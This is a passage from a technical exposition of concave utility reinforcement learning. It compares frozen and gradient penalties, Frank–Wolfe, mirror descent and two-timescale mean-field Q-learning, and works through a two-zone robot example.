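If $d^*$ is a best response to its own gradient reward, the last term is at most zero, so no other occupancy can score higher. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Geist, Pérolat and colleagues, 2022) combines the two directions by proving that, for concave $F$, the maximisers of $F$ are exactly the equilibria of the mean-field game with reward $\nabla F$. It also proves that this game is monotone exactly when $F$ is concave.

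When the objective has the form $F(d) = \langle d, f(d)\rangle$, the product rule shows what the frozen reward $f(d)$ was missing:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial d(s,a)} = f(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} d(s',a')\,\frac{\partial f(s',a')}{\partial d(s,a)}$$

The sum is the effect of one more visit to $(s,a)$ on the rewards for all visits. For the robot in B, it is $-2m$. A congestion toll has the same purpose when it charges each driver for the delay they cause others.

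Using the gradient also removes the earlier problem of how to assign the penalty to steps. If we subtract $2m^2$ at every step in either zone, the gradient reward is $1-4m-2m^2$ in B and $-2m^2$ in A, so the difference between the zones is still $1-4m$.

Under the gradient reward, concavity guarantees that the true loss is at most the exploitability. At $m=1/2$, for example, the exploitability is $1/2$ and the true loss is $1/8$. A designer can therefore bound the loss without knowing the optimum, but must solve one more RL problem to compute the bound.

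### When is the frozen penalty good enough?

Suppose that each visit to a state costs $h(x)$, where $x = d(s)$ is the share of time spent there. The total cost for that state is $x\,h(x)$, and its derivative is

$$h(x) + x\,h'(x)$$

The frozen penalty contains only $h(x)$ and omits the term $x\,h'(x)$. It still gives the right best responses if the omitted term is the same in every state, because subtracting the same constant at every step lowers every policy's return equally.

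For logarithmic penalties, the missing term $x\,h'(x)$ is constant. It equals 1 for both the entropy penalty, where $h(x) = \log x$, and the divergence from a trusted occupancy $\bar x$, where $h(x) = \log(x/\bar x)$. For a penalty of $\kappa x$ per visit, the missing term is another $\kappa x$, so the gradient is $2\kappa x$.

The table compares the two for a robot that receives a reward of 1 for each step in B. Costs are per step in B, relative to a step in A.

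| Total penalty | Frozen cost | Gradient cost | $m$ at the frozen fixed point | $m$ at the true optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m$ | $2$ | $2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence from a policy with 10% in B | $\log\frac{9m}{1-m}$ | $\log\frac{9m}{1-m}$ | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| $2m^2$ | $2m$ | $4m$ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $2m^3$ | $2m^2$ | $6m^2$ | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| $10(m-0.2)^2$ above a limit of 0.2 | $10(m-0.2)^2/m$ | $20(m-0.2)$ | 0.40 | 0.25 |

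If the penalty per visit is a power of the share, $\kappa x^p$, the designer can keep the frozen penalty and multiply it by $1+p$. This works for the quadratic and cubic rows but not for the soft limit in the last row, where the ratio of the gradient penalty to the frozen penalty falls from 10 at $m=0.25$ to 4 at $m=0.4$.

In the logarithmic case, the missing terms cancel only if the penalty applies in every state. If the robot's penalty is $\log(m/0.1)$ per step in B and zero in A, the frozen fixed point is at $m = 0.27$, but the best share is 0.10.

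A log barrier is defined on the occupancy as a whole, so it has no natural penalty per visit. Suppose the limit on B is 0.3 and the barrier is $-0.05\log(0.3-m)$. Its gradient gives a penalty of $0.05/(0.3-m)$ per step in B, which equals the reward when $m=0.25$. If the designer instead subtracts the barrier's current value from the reward at every step, the robot heads straight for B, as it did when every step incurred $2m^2$.

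### Averaging the best responses

The gradient reward alone does not stop the jumping. If the robot's share is below $1/4$, its best response is always B, and if it is above $1/4$, always A. The designer still has to average, and the standard procedure is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956 for maximising a concave function over a convex set. In RL, it keeps a mixture of policies and repeats four steps:

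1. Estimate the occupancy $\bar d$ of the mixture so far.
2. Compute the gradient reward $\nabla F(\bar d)$.
3. Run any standard RL algorithm on this reward to find a best response.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with weight $\eta$, and multiply the existing weights by $1-\eta$.

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues introduced this version in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) to make an agent spread its time as evenly as possible over the states. Geist and colleagues later showed that fictitious play, the averaged loop from mean-field games, is the same algorithm when the game's reward is a gradient.

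In the two-zone example, the robot starts in A with $m=0$. Each row averages all the best responses so far, without counting the starting policy.

| Round | Gradient reward in B | Best response | Average share in B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | always B | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −3 | always A | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | always A | 1/3 | 0.111 |
| 4 | −1/3 | always A | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0 | tie, A chosen | 1/5 | 0.120 |
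| 6 | 1/5 | always B | 1/3 | 0.111 |
| 7 | −1/3 | always A | 2/7 | 0.122 |
| 8 | −1/7 | always A | 1/4 | 0.125 |

The average reaches the optimum in round 4, leaves it because of the tie, and then moves around it at a shrinking distance. For $n \ge 2$, the loss after $n$ rounds is at most $1/(2n^2)$.

The general proof follows the gap between the optimal score and the mixture's score. With exact best responses and occupancies, Hazan and colleagues show that one round gives

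$$\text{gap}_{k+1} \le (1-\eta)\,\text{gap}_k + \beta\eta^2$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change. Concavity gives the first term, because the gradient reward never understates the gain from moving towards the optimum. The second term is the error from treating $F$ as linear during the step. Small steps make this error negligible but also slow progress, so the usual choice is to shrink $\eta$ over time. With $\eta = 2/(k+1)$ in round $k$, Geist and colleagues bound the gap after $T$ rounds by $2\beta R^2/(T+1)$, where $R$ is the largest distance between two achievable occupancies. They use this to derive the first convergence rate for fictitious play with discrete rounds in this class of games, with exploitability falling roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

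Hazan and colleagues allow for errors in both the RL step and the occupancy estimate, and use a small constant $\eta$ to control them. Their theorem requires about 32,000 rounds to get within 0.01 of the optimum in the robot's problem, whereas the plain average in the table stays that close from round 7 on.

For smooth objectives, the bound on the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth, since its gradient reward, $-\log d(s) - 1$, is infinite in a state the agent has never visited. Hazan and colleagues therefore add a small constant inside the logarithm, which makes the bound grow with the number of states. With 100 states and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 25 million rounds, each of which requires solving an RL problem. In Geist and colleagues' experiments, however, a few hundred rounds were enough to reach high entropy on a small grid.

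The divergence penalty can also have infinite gradients. If the trusted policy visits a state that the agent has so far avoided, the gradient reward for going there is unbounded. A designer who uses this penalty for safety needs to smooth it, or the agent will seek out every such state.

*Fully corrective* Frank–Wolfe improves the averaging by recalculating, in every round, the best weights for all the policies found so far. A robot that starts with "always A" and adds "always B" can then choose the weights $3/4$ and $1/4$ and reach the optimum immediately. Zahavy and colleagues point out that this variant converges geometrically when the penalty is strongly convex, because the achievable occupancies form a polytope. They also trace both versions back to Abbeel and Ng's early algorithms for imitating an expert. In the plain version, the gradient reward is the expert's occupancy minus the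 agent's, so the agent gets more reward in states where it has spent less time than the expert.

### From a mixture to one policy

The result has to be an average because an RL algorithm usually returns a deterministic policy, and the optimum may be a mix of deterministic policies. At the robot's optimum, the gradient reward is zero in both zones, so every policy earns the same return under it.

If the designer draws one policy from the mixture for each run, the result is the weighted coin toss from before, with a quarter of the runs entirely in B. The designer can instead apply the usual formula to the mixture's occupancy, which weights each policy by how often it visits the state in question:

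$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, d_k(s)\,\pi_k(a|s)}{\sum_k \alpha_k\, d_k(s)}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight of policy $k$ in the mixture. The factors $d_k(s)$ are necessary because a policy that rarely visits a state should have little influence on the action probabilities there. If the designer averages the action probabilities without these factors, the score can fall. Hazan and colleagues give a six-state example in which averaging two policies equally produces a policy with lower entropy than the average of the two policies' entropies.

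Even the correct formula can produce a policy that a safety designer would reject. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot starts in A. "Always B" then has a discounted share of 0.9 in B, so the mixture needs to give it a weight of about 0.28 to reach $1/4$. The combined policy crosses from A to B with a probability of about 0.04 per step and never returns. Its discounted share in B is exactly $1/4$, but a robot that runs for long enough will end up in B permanently. A policy that chooses B with probability 0.28 from either zone has the same discounted share and the same objective value, but keeps moving between the zones. If long deployments matter, the designer should penalise the long-run occupancy or add a term that distinguishes the two policies.

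### Mirror descent

Frank–Wolfe solves a complete RL problem in every round. Online mirror descent only evaluates the current policy, and it produces a randomised policy directly. In the version that Geist and colleagues test, each round has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient reward from the current policy's occupancy.
2. Compute the current policy's Q-function for that reward, and add $\alpha$ times this function to a running total.
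3. Set the next policy to the softmax of the total.

The robot's Q-values favour B by $1-4m$. If it starts with even probabilities and a step size of $\alpha=1$, its share of time in B goes from 0.5 to 0.269, 0.254, 0.251 and 0.250. The total stops changing only when the gradient reward for B is zero. If $\alpha$ is above about 2.7, the robot overshoots and never settles near $1/4$.

Geist and colleagues compared mirror descent with fictitious play on a small grid of four connected rooms. They used four objectives: spreading time evenly, matching a target distribution, collecting reward under a quadratic penalty for entering a costly area, and balancing three goals. Fictitious play ran for 300 rounds, and mirror descent used about the same number of policy evaluations. Mirror descent improved the objective faster and reached a lower exploitability on all four. The final entropies differed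 only slightly, though mirror descent had covered the rooms more evenly. The penalised task had more than one optimum. Fictitious play concentrated on one, while mirror descent spread its time over several.

These experiments used exact occupancies and a known model of the grid, so the comparison may differ when an agent has to estimate everything from experience. Mirror descent should have a practical advantage in that case, because adding up approximate Q-functions is probably easier than averaging approximate occupancies.

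At the time, the convergence proof for this algorithm covered only an idealised version with continuous rounds. Marin Moreno, Brégère and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent*, closed this gap with a slightly different method for episodes of fixed length. In each round, it maximises the return under the gradient reward minus a charge for departing from the previous policy. This brings back a Bellman recursion. With $g_n$ for the gradient reward at step $n$ and $\pi_k$ for the previous policy,

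$$Q_n(s,a) = g_n(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'|s')\,e^{\tau Q_{n+1}(s',a')}$$

The new policy is proportional to $\pi_k(a|s)\,e^{\tau Q_n(s,a)}$. The logarithm in the recursion replaces the usual maximum over actions and approaches it as the step size $\tau$ grows. The recursion is valid because $g_n$ stays fixed during the round. The penalty for moving away from $\pi_k$ keeps the occupancy from changing so much that the gradient becomes useless.

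After $K$ rounds, the best policy found so far is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the optimum. This bound shrinks more slowly than Frank–Wolfe's $1/T$ bound, but it does not require a smooth objective, and each round takes less computation. On the four-room grid, the method performed about as well as the older form of mirror descent.

*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) applies mirror descent to occupancies when an agent balances several rewards. It proves that the objective is *relatively smooth*, meaning its curvature never exceeds a fixed multiple of the curvature of the function that measures distance between occupancies. The standard theory of mirror descent then gives a convergence rate of $1/K$ for the latest occupancy instead of the best so far.

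### A game over prices

Zahavy and colleagues derive a whole family of such algorithms from a two-player game. The idea is to write a convex penalty as the highest of many linear ones. For the robot,

$$2m^2 = \max_p\,\Big(pm - \frac{p^2}{8}\Big)$$

where $p$ is a price per step in B. The best choice is $p = 4m$, which is the gradient cost. For a general convex penalty $\rho$, the term after the minus sign is the Fenchel conjugate,

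$$\rho^*(\lambda) = \sup_y\,\big(\langle\lambda,y\rangle - \rho(y)\big)$$

and $\rho(d)$ is the maximum of $\langle\lambda,d\rangle - \rho^*(\lambda)$ over all price tables $\lambda$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\max_d\,\min_\lambda\;\langle r-\lambda,\,d\rangle + \rho^*(\lambda)$$

One player chooses the policy, and the other chooses the penalties $\lambda$. Once the penalties are fixed, the policy player has an ordinary RL problem with the reward $r-\lambda$. In the robot's game, the solution is $p=1$ and $m=1/4$.

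Each player can use any low-regret method, meaning one whose average result is nearly as good as that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the average occupancy is then suboptimal by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. For many standard methods, this sum shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds. Frank–Wolfe is the special case in which the reward player chooses the gradient at the average occupancy so far and the policy player plays a best response.

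The game is especially useful for penalties with kinks. The peak penalty on danger sets has no single gradient when two sets tie for worst, and a reward that charges only for the current worst street will keep switching between them. But the penalty is also a maximum over weights,

$$\max_j d(S_j) = \max_w \sum_j w_j\, d(S_j)$$

where the weights $w_j$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The reward player can shift weight gradually towards the streets that the robot uses most. Zahavy and colleagues identify an existing imitation algorithm that does the same for the largest deviation from an expert's occupancy.

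The policy player doesn't have to solve its problem fully in every round. Zahavy and colleagues show that an algorithm that makes one update per round can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of samples that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ for approximate best responses. Their calculation assumes that the reward player already knows the occupancy. They conjecture that an agent that has to estimate the occupancy could keep the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate by reusing old experience to learn the transition probabilities.

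### What is lost without concavity

If $F$ is not concave, the best policy is still a best response to its own gradient reward, but so are other policies, including bad ones. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step in B and pays twice its per-step variance. The objective is

$$F = m - 2m(1-m) = -m + 2m^2$$

which is the original objective with the sign reversed. The gradient reward for B is $4m-1$. Staying in A is an equilibrium with a score of 0, and staying in B is an equilibrium with a score of 1. The share $m = 1/4$ is also an equilibrium, because the gradient reward is zero there, but its score of $-1/8$ is the lowest possible. Frank–Wolfe with small steps moves to A from any start below $1/4$ and to B from any start above it.

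Exploitability can't distinguish the three points either, since it is zero at all of them. Zahavy and colleagues note that the conjugate is convex even when the penalty is not, so the players can proceed as before and still obtain lower and upper bounds on the optimal cost. These bounds may be far apart. If the robot's cost is variance alone, for instance, the players can converge to an even mixture of A and B. This mixture has a cost of $1/4$, while the lower bound is 0, which the robot could have achieved by staying in either zone.

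### When the agent has to learn as it goes

The methods above need the gradient reward, which depends on the occupancy and so on transition probabilities that the agent may not know. The objective can also change over time. For example, the residents of a street might tolerate more deliveries on weekdays than on Sundays, and the robot might learn each day's penalty only that evening.

Marin Moreno and colleagues solve this version in their 2025 paper. After each episode, the agent learns that episode's objective, updates its estimate of the transition probabilities, and takes one mirror-descent step. A good policy may pass through states that the agent has hardly visited, where its estimates are poor, so they add an exploration bonus to the gradient reward. The bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a state and action that the agent has tried $n$ times at that point in the episode. The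 total regret over $T$ episodes, measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight, then grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. No earlier method had achieved this without special assumptions about the transitions. When the objective stays the same, the average loss falls to $\varepsilon$ after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, as Zahavy and colleagues had conjectured.

The agent has a harder task if it learns only its total score and never sees the formula. It can estimate the gradient by perturbing its behaviour slightly and observing the score, and regret then grows as $T^{3/4}$. This approach also requires either known transitions or a minimum probability of reaching every state from every other in one step. Designers who write their own penalty formula can avoid this problem, but it could arise if the penalty were, say, the number of complaints from residents.

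In one of the paper's experiments, an agent had to reach a target in the four-room grid while a quadratic penalty discouraged it from entering certain cells. After 1,000 episodes, an agent without the bonus had not reached the target. The agent with the bonus reached it and avoided the penalised cells. Because the objectives and transitions never changed in these tests, the results are better evidence for the bonus than for the method's ability to adapt.

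The bonus can make learning less safe because it rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states, which may include those the penalty is meant to discourage. Low total regret limits the cumulative damage during learning, but it doesn't rule out a few very bad episodes early on.

All these algorithms keep a separate estimate for every state. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, from November 2026, extends the approach to problems with too many states for that, provided a short list of known features determines the transition probabilities. The agent computes the gradient reward from its estimated occupancy, adds an exploration bonus when evaluating the policy, and multiplies its action probabilities by an exponential of the Q-values, much as in mirror descent. If it discards old data after every update, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$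 runs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. A new way of estimating the current policy's occupancy from data collected under older policies reduces this to $1/\varepsilon^2$, plus an error that depends on how flexible the policies are. The guarantee is for a mixture that picks one of the learned policies at random for each run.

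## What happens when values and occupancy are learned together at different speeds?

The methods so far work in rounds: fix a reward, learn or evaluate a policy, re-estimate the occupancy, and repeat. An agent could instead update its Q-values and its estimate of its own occupancy after every step, with no inner loop. Changing the relative speed of the two updates does not, alone, change what the two-zone robot learns, although researchers on mean-field games have claimed that this speed decides the outcome. According to them, a slow occupancy estimate leads to the game's equilibrium and a fast one to the best joint plan, which is what a safety designer wants, so a designer could repair the freeze-and-update loop by changing one step size. A later correction to the method helps the robot only partly.

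### Two coupled updates

Q-learning is an example of stochastic approximation, in which a learner corrects an estimate a little after each noisy observation. The two-timescale version corrects two estimates that depend on each other:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha_k\big(f(x_k,y_k) - x_k + \text{noise}\big), \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + \beta_k\big(g(x_k,y_k) - y_k + \text{noise}\big)$$

The step sizes must satisfy three conditions:

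$$\sum_k \alpha_k = \sum_k \beta_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k (\alpha_k^2 + \beta_k^2) < \infty, \qquad \frac{\beta_k}{\alpha_k} \to 0$$

The first condition lets both estimates move as far as necessary from a bad start. The second shrinks the steps quickly enough for the noise to average out. The third makes $y$ slower and slower relative to $x$. For example, $\alpha_k = 1/k^{0.6}$ and $\beta_k = 1/k$ meet all three, and after 10,000 steps the step size for $x$ is about 40 times the step size for $y$.

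While $y$ barely changes, $x$ has time for many updates. Suppose that for any fixed $y$, the fast update would converge to some value $x^*(y)$. Then $x$ will be close to $x^*(y)$ before $y$ has moved noticeably, and will stay close as $y$ drifts. The slow update therefore behaves almost as if $x$ had already settled, and follows the equation

$$\dot y = g(x^*(y),\, y) - y$$

Vivek Borkar turned this argument into a convergence theorem in 1997. The theorem assumes that $f$, $g$ and $x^*$ are Lipschitz, and that each of the two equations has a single stable rest point to which solutions converge from every starting point. The last condition is the hardest to check, and the papers on occupancy mostly assume it for the slow equation.

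### The algorithm and the claim

Let $J(\pi;\mu)$ be the discounted return of policy $\pi$ when the net rewards come from a distribution $\mu$, and let $\mu^\pi$ be the long-run distribution that $\pi$ produces. The two mean-field problems are then

$$\text{game:}\quad \hat\pi \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi;\hat\mu) \ \text{ with } \ \hat\mu = \mu^{\hat\pi}, \qquad\qquad \text{control:}\quad \pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi;\mu^\pi)$$

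In the game, the maximisation holds the state distribution constant, and the resulting policy must then reproduce that distribution, so the solution is a fixed point. In the control problem, the distribution changes with the policy during the maximisation, and the solution is the designer's optimum.

Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, proposed one algorithm for both. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$, the learner makes two corrections:

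$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \rho^\mu\,(\delta_{s'} - \mu)$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \rho^Q\Big[f(s,a,\mu) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

Here $\delta_{s'}$ is the distribution with all its weight on $s'$, and $f$ is the table of net rewards. (These papers minimise costs, so their formulas have a minimum where this one has a maximum.) Suppose the robot's estimate of $m$ is 0.2 when it moves into B, and $\rho^\mu = 0.1$. The estimate rises to 0.28, so the robot's net reward in B is $1 - 0.56 = 0.44$.

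If $\rho^\mu$ is much smaller than $\rho^Q$, the Q-values become optimal for the current $\mu$ before $\mu$ changes much. The occupancy then drifts towards that of the best response and can stop only at an equilibrium. If $\rho^\mu$ is much larger, the occupancy estimate tracks the policy, so every Q-update uses penalties that match current behaviour. Angiuli and colleagues argued that this second regime solves the control problem, because the distribution in that problem also changes instantly with the policy.

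For the robot, slow occupancy is a real improvement on the freeze-and-update loop. With a softmax policy at temperature $\tau$ and a discount factor of 0.9, its share of time in B follows

$$\dot m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.9(1-2m)/\tau}} - m$$

The right-hand side falls as $m$ rises and is zero at $m = 1/2$. The share therefore settles at 1/2 at any temperature, including the low ones at which the loop alternates forever, but 1/2 is still the wrong share.

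The definition of $J$ bases the penalty on long-run occupancy but discounts the rewards, so early rewards count most. This matters for safety because a policy can score well while spending its early steps in the penalized state. Suppose the robot starts in B, leaves with probability 0.001 per step, and returns from A with probability 0.00001. Its long-run share in B is only 1%, so the penalty is tiny, but it typically spends its first 1,000 steps or so there. Its discounted return is about 9.7, while a robot that starts from its own long-run distribution can earn at most 1.25, at $m = 1/4$. Angiuli and colleagues expect the best policy not to depend on the starting state under suitable conditions, but in this example it does. A designer should therefore use the second version, where the return is $F/(1-\gamma)$.

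### Speed does not move the rest points

The algorithm can settle only where both corrections are zero on average. When the Q-correction is zero, $Q$ is optimal for the reward with $\mu$ held fixed. When the occupancy correction is zero, $\mu$ is the long-run distribution of the policy derived from $Q$. Together these conditions define a consistent fixed point, and neither depends on the step sizes. With a single occupancy estimate, the ratio of speeds may therefore affect which fixed point the learner reaches, or whether it reaches one, but it cannot make the optimum a fixed point if it isn't one already.

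The robot's learning process has only one fixed point. When the occupancy estimate updates quickly, the Q-values spiral towards a tie between the zones instead of approaching it directly, but learning still ends at $m = 1/2$ with a score of 0.

An example from the 2024 convergence paper by Angiuli and colleagues shows the problem more starkly. An agent in state 0 or state 1 chooses to stay or move, and 1% of its choices have the opposite effect. Each step in state 1 costs 1. Every step in either state also costs 5 times the share of the population in state 0. This second cost doesn't affect the choice of a learner with one accurate occupancy estimate, because it is the same in both states. The learner will therefore stay in state 0, whichever update is faster. The average cost is then 4.96 per step, compared with 1.04 if everyone stayed in state 1.

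### A separate occupancy for every action

The same paper corrects the algorithm. In working out the proof, Angiuli and colleagues found that the control case needs a separate distribution for every pair of state and action. For a policy $\pi$ and a pair $(s,a)$, let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy that always takes $a$ in state $s$ and otherwise agrees with $\pi$. The modified Q-function, which the 2021 paper had already defined, is

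$$Q^\pi(s,a) = f(s,a,\mu^{\tilde\pi}) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t,\mu^\pi)\Big]$$

The first reward uses the occupancy that would result if the agent adopted the change for good. All later rewards use the old occupancy.

In the two-state example, suppose the policy heads for state 1 and stays there, so only 1% of the population is in state 0. If the agent instead stays when in state 0, the altered policy stays put everywhere and, because choices occasionally fail, spends half its time in each state. The first step in state 0 therefore costs 2.5 if the agent stays and 0.05 if it moves. With a discount factor of 0.5, the full modified costs are 3.05 for staying and 1.09 for moving, so moving looks much better. An ordinary Q-function would have used the same population cost for both actions.

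To learn these values, the algorithm keeps a separate copy of the agent for each state-action pair, with its own trajectory and its own distribution $\mu^{(s,a)}$. The copy for $(s,a)$ takes action $a$ whenever it is in $s$ and follows the softmax policy elsewhere. The algorithm updates $Q(s,a)$ only when this copy is in $s$. With ten states and two actions, the algorithm needs 20 trajectories and 200 occupancy entries, far fewer than the grid over distributions that full dynamic programming would need. However, a single robot can't supply the data, because it can't follow 20 different policies at once.

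In the simulations, the game version put about 99% of the population in state 0 and the control version put about 99% in state 1, as the theory predicts. The results held for many combinations of step sizes within each regime. The control version's occupancy estimates fluctuated more because they were updated quickly.

### Does this restore policy improvement?

Greedy improvement fails with a frozen penalty because the penalty changes once the agent adopts the new policy. The modified Q-function accounts for some of this change in advance. Angiuli and colleagues state a theorem that if $Q^\pi(s,a)$ exceeds the current value of $s$, then altering the policy to take $a$ in $s$ makes it do better from every state.

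The two-zone robot is a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose that 1% of its moves go to the wrong zone, so that every policy has a unique long-run distribution. If it always chooses A, then $m = 0.01$ and the net reward in B is 0.98. With a discount factor of 0.9, zone A has a value of 0.09 and zone B a value of 1.07. Choosing B when in A has a modified Q-value of 0.95, far above 0.09, so by the theorem this change should raise the value of both zones. But the new policy switches zones at nearly every step and spends half its time in B, where the net reward is now zero, so the value of both zones falls to 0.

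The altered policy takes its first step in A, where there is no penalty to correct. The rewards that made the change look attractive come later, in B, and the modified Q-function still computes them from the old occupancy. The published proof fails at the same point because it replaces the old occupancy with the new one wherever the agent's action is unchanged, wrongly assuming that the reward is then unchanged too. The modified Q-function corrects only one term of the sum, which is enough in the two-state example, where the population cost appears at every step, but not in general.

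### Can the corrected version find a randomised optimum?

The 2024 theory doesn't cover this case. Angiuli and colleagues assume that the control problem has a unique optimal policy and that each state has a single best action under it, so the optimum must be deterministic. The last step of their construction selects the best action in each state. The robot's optimum, however, requires randomisation if the policy depends only on the current zone.

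The algorithm uses a softmax policy, which randomises, so it might still come close. We can calculate where it settles in the robot example. The table shows the long-run share of time in B, with the score in brackets, for a discount factor of 0.9 and no wrong moves. The best possible entry is 0.25 (0.125).

| Temperature | One estimate, frozen reward | Separate estimates, modified Q | One estimate, gradient reward |
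|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (0) | 0.41 (0.072) | 0.38 (0.090) |
| 0.25 | 0.50 (0) | 0.38 (0.090) | 0.31 (0.119) |
| 0.1 | 0.50 (0) | 0.41 (0.073) | 0.28 (0.124) |
| 0.01 | 0.50 (0) | 0.48 (0.023) | 0.25 (0.125) |

The separate estimates help, but the share does not fall below about 0.38 at any temperature. Lowering the temperature normally makes a softmax policy more accurate, but here it eventually makes the policy worse. The robot then comes close to always switching zones, which scores 0.

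The last column replaces the frozen reward in B, $1-2m$, with the gradient reward, $1-4m$. With this change, one occupancy estimate is enough, and the rest point is the same at both speeds. A designer who knows the penalty formula has little reason to run a copy of the agent for every state and action. The modified Q-function is more useful when the agent only observes its costs and nobody can write down their derivative.

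The game theorem has a similar restriction, because it assumes an equilibrium in which the agent splits evenly between equally good actions. The penalty of $2m$ satisfies this assumption, since its equilibrium share is 1/2, but $3m$ doesn't, since its share is 1/3. With $3m$, the softmax learner still approaches 1/3 as the temperature falls, but this doesn't follow from the paper's error bound.

### Choosing between rest points

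If there are several rest points, the ratio of speeds can matter even with one occupancy estimate. An, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*, illustrate this with a system in which $Q$ and $\mu$ are single numbers:

$$\dot\mu = \rho^\mu\,(Q-1)(\mu-Q), \qquad \dot Q = -\rho^Q\,\big(\mu-\tfrac12\big)(\mu-Q+1)$$

If $Q$ is fast, it settles at $\mu+1$. Substituting this into the first equation gives $\dot\mu = -\rho^\mu\mu$, so the system ends at $(Q,\mu) = (1,0)$. If $\mu$ is fast, it settles at $Q$, and by the second equation the system ends at $(1/2,1/2)$. The system also has an unstable rest point at $(1,1/2)$. In simulations with step sizes of 1 and 0.001, the runs that An and colleagues show started from different points, but each ended at the point predicted by its ratio of speeds.

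Both stable points remain stable at every ratio, provided the steps are small. A run that begins close enough to either one will stay there, so the ratio determines where a run ends up only if it begins further away. The system also has no states, actions or rewards, so it is not a decision process, and it makes no sense to call one point an equilibrium and the other an optimum. In a decision process with one occupancy estimate, all the candidates would be consistent fixed points, and the designer's optimum would normally not be among them.

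An and colleagues also prove a convergence bound for fixed step sizes. Their proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of error that shrinks as the algorithm runs:

$$\mathcal{L}_k = W\,\min_{Q^*}\|Q_k - Q^*\|_\infty + \|\mu_k - \tilde\mu_k\|_{TV}$$

The first term is the distance from $Q_k$ to the nearest fixed point, multiplied by a weight $W$. The second is the distance from the occupancy estimate to the true long-run distribution of the current policy. They show that

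$$\mathcal{L}_k \le (1-c)^k\,\mathcal{L}_0 + \frac{C\,\rho^Q}{c}$$

where $c$ depends on both step sizes and $C$ also depends on how sensitive the problem is. The minimum in the first term is there because fixed points are generally not unique. It also means that the bound concerns the distance to *some* solution of the single-estimate equations. It doesn't show that fast occupancy leads to the control optimum.

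The bound applies only when $c$ is positive, which requires $\rho^\mu$ to exceed a threshold roughly proportional to $L_Q$, a limit on how strongly the agent's movements react to its Q-values. Changing $\rho^Q$ does not remove this threshold, so if a designer slows the occupancy estimate by shrinking $\rho^\mu$, the bound eventually stops applying. An and colleagues nevertheless present the result as covering every ratio of step sizes.

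### Can a greedy policy satisfy the assumptions?

The proof requires a finite constant $L_Q$ such that, for any two Q-tables, the resulting transition probabilities differ by at most $L_Q$ times the largest difference between the tables (plus a term for differences in occupancy). But An and colleagues define a policy that always picks the best action, so it jumps when actions tie, just as the best response did in the freeze-and-update loop. With finitely many actions, no finite $L_Q$ works for all Q-tables unless the competing actions have the same effect on transitions.

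The 2024 paper by Angiuli and colleagues avoids this problem by using a softmax policy, which makes $L_Q$ finite. But lower temperatures make $L_Q$ larger, which in An and colleagues' bound would also raise the threshold for $\rho^\mu$. In Angiuli and colleagues' analysis, a simple contraction argument would show that the slow equation has a single stable rest point, but only at high temperatures. They want low temperatures for accuracy, so they assume that the equation has such a point and verify this separately for their example.

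The second assumption in An and colleagues' paper is a Doeblin condition. It requires that wherever the agent is, some common distribution accounts for a fraction $\beta$ of its next move, with $\beta$ above one half. The agent's starting point then quickly stops affecting where it is. If the two-zone robot always switches zones, its next moves from A and B have nothing in common, so $\beta$ is zero. To meet the condition under that policy, more than half of its moves would have to land it in a zone at random. Angiuli and colleagues assume much less when the movement probabilities do not depend on the occupancy. They require only that every state has some chance of following every other, which is true of a robot that makes the wrong move 1% of the time.

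### A fast estimate may mostly reflect the current state

With a fixed step size of $\rho^\mu$, the state the agent has just entered gets a weight of at least $\rho^\mu$ in the estimate. When the robot is in B, it therefore tends to overestimate the share of time it spends there. If its visits are independent, the expected estimate is $m + \rho^\mu(1-m)$.

This is negligible when $\rho^\mu$ is small, but An and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their control experiment. Their agent moves along a line, where $x$ is its position and $m$ now stands for the population's average position. Apart from the cost of moving, it pays

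$$0.25\,(x-1.5m)^2 + 0.5\,(x-0.6)^2 + 5m^2$$

In the game, an individual cannot affect $m$ and so ignores the last term, and the equilibrium average is 0.8. The control optimum includes that term and has an average of 0.054. If an agent substitutes its own position for $m$, its cost becomes $0.0625x^2 + 0.5(x-0.6)^2 + 5x^2$, which is lowest at $x = 0.054$, so this crude learner has exactly the right average. With a step of 0.5, the real learner partly makes this substitution, since at least half of its estimate is its own position. This may partly explain why a single estimate can appear to solve the control problem on this benchmark.

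The same settings would fail for the two-zone robot. Whenever the robot was in B, its estimate of $m$ would be at least 0.5, so its net reward there would never be positive. It would learn to stay in A and score 0. Matching the control solution on the linear benchmark is weak evidence that learning occupancy quickly works on other problems.

### Learning along one trajectory

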